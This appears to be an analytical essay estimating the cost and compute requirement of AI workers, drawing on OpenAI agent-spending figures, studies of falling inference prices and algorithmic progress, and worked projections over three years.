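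Dividing $600 by eight hours gives $75, which is how much AI one human researcher uses per hour. It is not an hourly wage for an AI researcher, because it can rise or fall without any change in the price of an hour of AI work. For example, a researcher who gives an agent one bug might spend $2, and a colleague who gives agents 50 bugs might spend $100, though each fix costs $2.

Median spending was close to zero in February, about $50 a day in April and $150 in June, then rose to roughly $600 by late August. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, finds the same trend in more recent growth. An hour of AI work surely didn't become many times more expensive in six months. Researchers were giving agents more to do, and perhaps using a more expensive model. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) guesses that the jump in late July came when employees got access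 to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

The $600 a day is for the median person, whereas the 3.1 agent-workdays that OpenAI's research organisation uses for each human workday is a total for the whole organisation, and a few heavy users account for much of it. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the company's employees at the 99th percentile were already running more than 60 hours of agent work a day in June. Dividing $600 by 3.1, which gives $194 a day or $24 an hour, is therefore not a reliable way to estimate what an agent costs.

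We should divide the average daily use per researcher, which is at least $940. The top tenth of researchers use at least $7,000 a day each, which adds $700 to the average, and the next 40% use at least $600 each, which adds $240. If the figures cover the same people and the same days, dividing $940 by 3.1 gives at least $300 per agent-workday, or $38 per agent-hour. This is reasonably close to the $50 for Fable 5.

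Even $38 isn't the cost of one AI worker, because an agent may get more or less done in an hour than a person would. If a researcher sets five agents on the same problem and keeps the best answer, five agent-hours produce one useful result. But an agent might also do in ten minutes what would take a person a day. OpenAI also values the tokens at its list prices, which are probably several times what it costs the company to produce them.

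### The methods compared

The rental costs in this table assume H100s at $3.40 an hour, 8-bit arithmetic and 10% utilisation. The token prices are what a customer would pay the developer. They are based on output prices for the thinking rate and GPT-5, and on SemiAnalysis's actual costs for the analysts' work. Neither column includes the cost of checking, failed attempts or other computers.

| Method | FLOP/s per worker | H100s per worker | Rental per worker-hour | Tokens per worker-hour | Main uncertainty |
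|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, usual figure | 10^15 | 5 | $17 | no token price | Whether an AI needs as much computation as a brain |
| Brain, Carlsmith's range | 10^13 to 10^17 | 0.05 to 500 | $0.17 to $1,700 | no token price | How much of the brain's biology matters |
| Thinking rate, on Kimi K3 | 1.8 × 10^12 | 0.009 | $0.03 | $0.01 to $0.75 on other models | How much work a model's token does |
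| Software tasks, on GPT-5 | 3 × 10^12 to 1.7 × 10^14 | 0.015 to 0.9 | $0.05 to $2.90 | $1 to $10 | The size of GPT-5 and how many tokens a task takes |
| Analysts' work, on Kimi K3 | 5 × 10^12 to 2 × 10^13 | 0.025 to 0.1 | $0.09 to $0.34 | $0.90 to $3.75 on Opus 4.7 | Whether a few chosen jobs represent the rest |

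## How algorithmic progress shifts the requirement

The cost of having an AI do a given piece of work has been falling fast. It can fall because the work takes less computation, because chips get cheaper, or because the companies selling AI accept thinner margins:

**price of a task = FLOP for the task × hardware cost per FLOP × seller's markup**

The compute requirement for an AI worker falls only when the same work takes fewer FLOP. If NVIDIA halved its prices, an AI worker would cost less but would need just as many FLOP/s, so the chips OpenAI already has could run no more workers than before. Because outsiders can usually see only the price, most estimates of algorithmic progress start from prices and try to remove the effects of hardware and profit margins.

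### From falling prices to falling computation

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses token prices from April 2024 to November 2025, collected from archived copies of the Artificial Analysis website. To calculate the cost of running a model on a benchmark, it multiplies the prices of the model's cheapest provider by the number of tokens the model used in Epoch AI's tests. A model with cheap tokens can therefore still be expensive if it uses many of them.

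They did this for three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, which has PhD-level science questions; a mock version of AIME, a mathematics competition; and SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software bugs. They then fitted an equation of this form to each:

**log(price) = a + b × performance + c × time**

The value of c shows how fast the price changes for models with the same score. The main results leave out any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one, because a buyer who cares about cost wouldn't choose it.

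| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price, all models | Open models only | Open models, after removing cheaper hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6-fold | 3.2-fold (1.5 to 6.8) |
| AIME | 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7-fold | 3.3-fold (1.4 to 7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold (0.7 to 32) | too few models | too few models |

The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals. Gundlach and colleagues summarise the overall fall as 5- to 10-fold a year.

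Looking only at open models is a way to remove profit margins from the price trend, because anyone can host an open model and competition should keep its price close to the cost of the hardware. The analysis assumes that the cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year, so a dollar buys 1.43 times as much each year. It attributes the remaining threefold annual fall in price to algorithms. On AIME, the full fall of almost 12-fold is roughly the product of 3.3 for algorithms, 1.43 for hardware and 2.5 for margins. On GPQA Diamond, margins account for a factor of only about 1.2.

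The threefold rate depends on selecting the best-value models. Across all the open models, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, which is less than the assumed gain from hardware and so leaves no algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues think many of those models were designed for other goals, such as speed. That is plausible, and a company hiring AI workers would also look for good value. Still, the typical model may be improving much more slowly than threefold a year. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?*, which also tries to remove the effects of hardware and competition, gives a range of 3- to 10-fold a year and warns of significant uncertainty.

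"Algorithms" here means everything except hardware prices and margins, including software that makes better use of a chip. Speculative decoding, for example, makes tokens cheaper but does slightly more arithmetic, because the work spent on wrong guesses is wasted. The number of FLOP needed for a task may therefore be falling more slowly than threefold a year. This hardly matters for estimating how many AI workers a set of chips can run, since higher utilisation raises that number just as a lower FLOP requirement does.

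### Faster and slower estimates

Epoch AI's estimate is higher. In *The plunging price of thought*, Emberson and Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. They found that this price has fallen 47% a quarter since 2023. At that rate, about 8% of the original price (0.53^4) is left after a year, which is a 13-fold fall.

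Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond with an OpenAI reasoning model cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question. This 725-fold fall, or about 80-fold a year, is an extreme case. The average fall in cost was 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold a year for games.

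The two studies disagree less than their headlines suggest. Both count the tokens a model uses, and Epoch AI's rate for mathematics is within Gundlach and colleagues' interval for AIME. But Emberson and Roodman covered a longer period and let the buyer choose among reasoning settings and token budgets as well as models, which makes it easier to find a low price. They also didn't separate the effect of algorithms from the effects of hardware and profit margins. If Gundlach and colleagues' corrections for those effects applied to the 13-fold fall in price that Emberson and Roodman found, algorithms would account for a fall of about 4- to 8-fold.

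Their average also covers a decline that slows over time. The price of a new level of performance falls 66% a quarter at first, or 75-fold a year, but two years later only 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern, with prices falling 31-fold a year for the highest GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. If so, much of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins, and the compute requirement falls more steadily than the price.

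Epoch AI previously estimated that the price per token for a given level of performance was falling 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. This measure leaves out the extra tokens that reasoning models need.

At the other extreme, Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds that the price per token at constant capability fell only about 40% a year, or less than twofold, between January 2025 and July 2026, and didn't fall at all in the first seven months of 2026. The figure comes from a price index for the whole market, like those that statistical agencies use for computers, so it reflects all the models on sale instead of the cheapest one at each capability level.

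Algorithms may have kept improving during that pause, because a steady price per token can hide a falling compute requirement when chips become more expensive. Demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the supply of chips, according to Epoch AI, and the rent on an H100 rose by 40% in 2026. Assuming that hardware costs still fall by 30% a year, which was reasonable for 2024, would therefore make the estimate of algorithmic progress too low. Subsidies can make it too high. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that investors have paid for some of the price cuts by covering AI companies' losses.

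Better hardware can also be mistaken for better algorithms. On Li's index, the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of arithmetic supported about 1.8 times as many agents. The gain came from memory and the links between chips, so each agent still needs the same number of FLOP. If algorithms also improved threefold that year, the world's chips could run about 14 times as many AI workers by the end of it. A forecaster who looked only at arithmetic would expect about 8 times as many.

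### Smaller models and shorter answers

A developer can reduce the computation for a task by making each token cheaper or by using fewer tokens.

Distillation reduces the computation needed per token. The developer has a large model write out its reasoning on many problems, then trains a smaller model to imitate it. Finding a good line of reasoning is harder than copying one, so the small model can become far better than ordinary training would have made it. If it has a tenth of the large model's parameters and writes answers of the same length, the work takes about a tenth of the computation.

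Sparse models save computation by using only some of their parameters on each token. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters, so a model that used all 2.8 trillion would need 27 times as much computation per token. The true saving is smaller, because a model that used every parameter could probably match K3 with fewer than 2.8 trillion. Gundlach and colleagues found that sparse models offered the best value at medium and high scores, while models that use all their parameters did so only at the lowest scores. They suggest that experts, the blocks a sparse model chooses between, may stop being useful below a certain size. The sparse models were also newer, so other improvements may explain part of their advantage.

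Lower-precision numbers cut the cost of running an AI worker without changing the FLOP/s it needs. An H100 does twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, but each still counts as one operation. Shorter numbers also take up less memory. At 16 bits per weight, K3 would need at least 70 H100s just to hold its weights, compared with 18 at four bits. Developers can shorten the numbers only so far before rounding errors make the model worse.

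Developers can also train a smaller model for longer, which takes more computation during training but less when the model runs. Suppose a model with 250 billion parameters, trained on 40 trillion tokens, could match one with 500 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion. The fourfold increase in training text is only illustrative.

| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 500 billion | 250 billion |
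| Training text | 10 trillion tokens | 40 trillion tokens |
| Training compute | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Compute to run, per token | 10^12 FLOP | 5 × 10^11 FLOP |

The smaller model takes an extra 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train and saves 5 × 10^11 FLOP on every token after that, so it makes up for the extra training computation after 60 trillion tokens. OpenAI was producing about 19 trillion tokens a day in late 2025, and at that rate 60 trillion would take roughly three days.

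Savings like these make it worthwhile for companies with many users to train models well past the point that makes best use of the training budget. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on about 670 tokens for each active parameter, compared with 20 under the Chinchilla rule, although that rule comes from models that use all their parameters for every token.

The number of tokens per task has fallen too. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's small o4-mini model needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each of GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold. If the difference in token prices reflects a difference in compute per token, the compute needed for this score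 also fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

Some of that came from training models to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models also seem to do more in the computation for each token, so they can skip steps that older models had to write out.

Other evidence doesn't depend on prices. Open models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card match the benchmark scores of the best models from a year or less earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. A graphics card can do only a limited number of operations a second, so the computation needed to reach those scores must have fallen. However, benchmark scores may overstate what small models can do.

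### Reasoning models spend more to do more

Reasoning works against all these savings because it takes many more tokens to reach an answer, but the extra tokens have made models much more capable. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI finds that the best score on it has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

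In a March 2026 revision of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues measured how much of the recent progress came from higher spending. When they held the cost of running the benchmark constant, scores on GPQA Diamond rose only about half as fast. For AIME and SWE-bench Verified, the difference was only 14% and 12%. They suggest that models improved at mathematics and coding largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training reinforces whatever worked. Such training doesn't directly make the model more expensive to run.

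Ord thinks reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching a model to make good use of longer answers. To get the benefit, a company has to pay for those longer answers every time somebody uses the model, whereas it pays for training only once. He based this partly on two charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. With 100 times as much computation at runtime, o1's score on AIME rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning, it rose only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, getting from 20% to 80% through training alone would take 10,000 times as much.

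Epoch AI agrees that new abilities often have a large runtime cost at first but doubts that the cost stays high. Ord's figures came from the best models of the time, so they couldn't show how cheap the same work became later. The o1 charts also had few points and no numbers on the horizontal axis, and a later training method improved more than twice as fast with added computation as an earlier one. If the cost of a fixed ability falls tenfold a year, a task that cost $50,000 when a model first managed it would cost $500 two years later.

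Ord and Epoch AI can both be right, since Ord describes the newest abilities and Epoch AI describes what happens to those abilities afterwards. Gundlach and colleagues' data show both trends. The price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, while the price of running the best model rose 3- to 18-fold. The second range is much less certain because it comes from only five to seven record-setting models on each benchmark.

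### Three years of progress, worked through

This table assumes that the computing power required for a fixed set of tasks falls by a factor of three each year. It shows the decline from two starting points, the roughly 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s implied by Epoch AI's median for GPT-5 and the usual brain-based figure.

| | Start | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
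| From tokens and tasks | 5 × 10^13 | 1.7 × 10^13 | 5.6 × 10^12 | 2 × 10^12 |
| From the brain | 10^15 | 3.3 × 10^14 | 1.1 × 10^14 | 4 × 10^13 |

If algorithmic progress cuts the requirement threefold each year, it falls by a factor of 27 in three years. The chips that Epoch AI estimated could run 7 million AI workers could then run about 190 million, all doing the kinds of task that GPT-5 could do in 2025.

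Brains don't become more efficient from one year to the next, so the row for the brain applies to the case where the first AI that can do a whole job happens to need 10^15 FLOP/s. Developers could then improve that program as they have improved earlier ones, and after three years it would need slightly less than the 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s that the other row starts with.

The computing requirement depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. With twofold progress a year, a requirement of 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s falls to 6 × 10^12 after three years. With tenfold progress a year, it falls to 5 × 10^10. At that level, a model producing 8.4 tokens a second, Epoch AI's rate for human thought, could have only about 3 billion active parameters. Epoch AI suspects that models below some size can't be good general agents however well their developers distil them, so tenfold progress might not last for three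 years.

A rising standard of work can cancel the whole improvement. Suppose that agents can at first do only routine tasks, which take 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s per worker. Three years later, those tasks take 2 × 10^12, but the agents have also learned to do harder ones, which take 10^14 and make up half of their working hours. The average is then

**(2 × 10^12 + 10^14) ÷ 2 = 5.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s**

which is almost exactly where it started, although no task has become more expensive. A forecaster who watched only the average would conclude that there had been no algorithmic progress.

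Something like this may already be happening. In METR's tests, work at the limit of a model's abilities has cost about the same per human hour from one model to the next, while work that was at the limit two years ago has become far cheaper.

If the harder tasks increase computation faster than better algorithms reduce it, the average rises. A company whose standard of work took nine times as much computation each year as the year before, not counting algorithmic savings, would see its requirement triple annually even though algorithms became three times as efficient each year. After three years, it would need 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s per worker, more than the usual figure for the brain.

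### Do gains in training make models cheaper to run?

Forecasts of the AI workforce often start from progress in training, which is also usually estimated at about threefold a year. At that rate, developers can train a model of a given ability with a third of the computation they needed a year earlier. Whether the model also takes less computation to run depends on how they reduced the training computation.

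- If they train a model of the same size on a third of the text, each token takes as much computation to produce as before.
- If they reduce the size and the text equally, each falls by the square root of three. The model is about 1.7 times smaller and 1.7 times cheaper to run.
- If they keep using the same amount of text and the whole saving comes from size, the model is three times cheaper to run.

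Over three years, the requirement of 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s would stay the same in the first case, fall to about 10^13 in the second and fall to 2 × 10^12 in the third. Equal reductions are a natural assumption because the best model size grows roughly with the square root of training compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a threefold reduction a year for runtime, which is more than 1.7, as would be expected if distillation and longer training bring further savings. But 1.7 is within their intervals, so their data don't rule out the slower rate.

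Developers can also use algorithmic progress to build a more capable model instead of one that needs less computation. Davidson assumed that they would, with each new generation taking ten times as much computation per token, while Aschenbrenner expected the cost per token to stay roughly flat.

So far Aschenbrenner seems closer to right about computation per token. Kimi K3 is far more capable than GPT-4 but, if the leaked details about GPT-4 are accurate, uses less than half as many parameters on each token. The best closed models may be much larger, though, which weakens this evidence. The number of tokens per task has also grown enormously since GPT-4, which didn't write pages of hidden reasoning before answering. The total computation for a difficult task could therefore have risen about as much as Davidson expected, even though the model didn't grow tenfold.

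### From benchmarks to whole jobs

All these rates come from benchmarks, but the computing power needed to match a worker depends on the jobs the AI must do. SWE-bench Verified is the benchmark closest to ordinary paid work, and it has the weakest evidence. Gundlach and colleagues' interval for the yearly change in price runs from a 32-fold fall to a rise of almost 50%.

Small models may also be better at benchmarks than at work. Epoch AI notes that heavily distilled models do unusually well on tests but seem more brittle in general. A small model can learn from a larger one how to answer exam questions without learning what to do when a customer's spreadsheet has two columns with the same name. If small models do have this weakness, the compute needed to reach a given exam score will fall faster than the compute needed to do a job.

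Test questions that leak into training data could have a similar effect. Zhu examined nine of the benchmarks that place older and newer models on a single scale of ability, and six showed signs consistent with such leaks. Leaving out those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but under two of the statistical methods Zhu tried, the estimated yearly factor by which prices fell became 1.5 to 1.7 times smaller. An estimate of progress can be wrong even when the ranking is not in dispute, because it depends on how far apart the models are in ability.

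Zhu's data don't establish that the price of a completed task fell at constant quality, but they don't refute Emberson and Roodman either. Zhu had token counts from only one date, in mid-2026, and had to assume that each model used the same number of tokens in earlier months. The data also include only 14 of the 87 models that Emberson and Roodman found to be the cheapest at some level of performance.

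A better test would use the same realistic tasks every year, with known human times, and record the least computation any open model needed to succeed. It would also have to count the computation used in failed attempts. Suppose a new model uses a tenth as much computation per attempt as an old one but succeeds 40% of the time instead of 80%. The computation per success falls only fivefold. The human work of checking also doubles, because each success takes an average of 2.5 attempts instead of 1.25.
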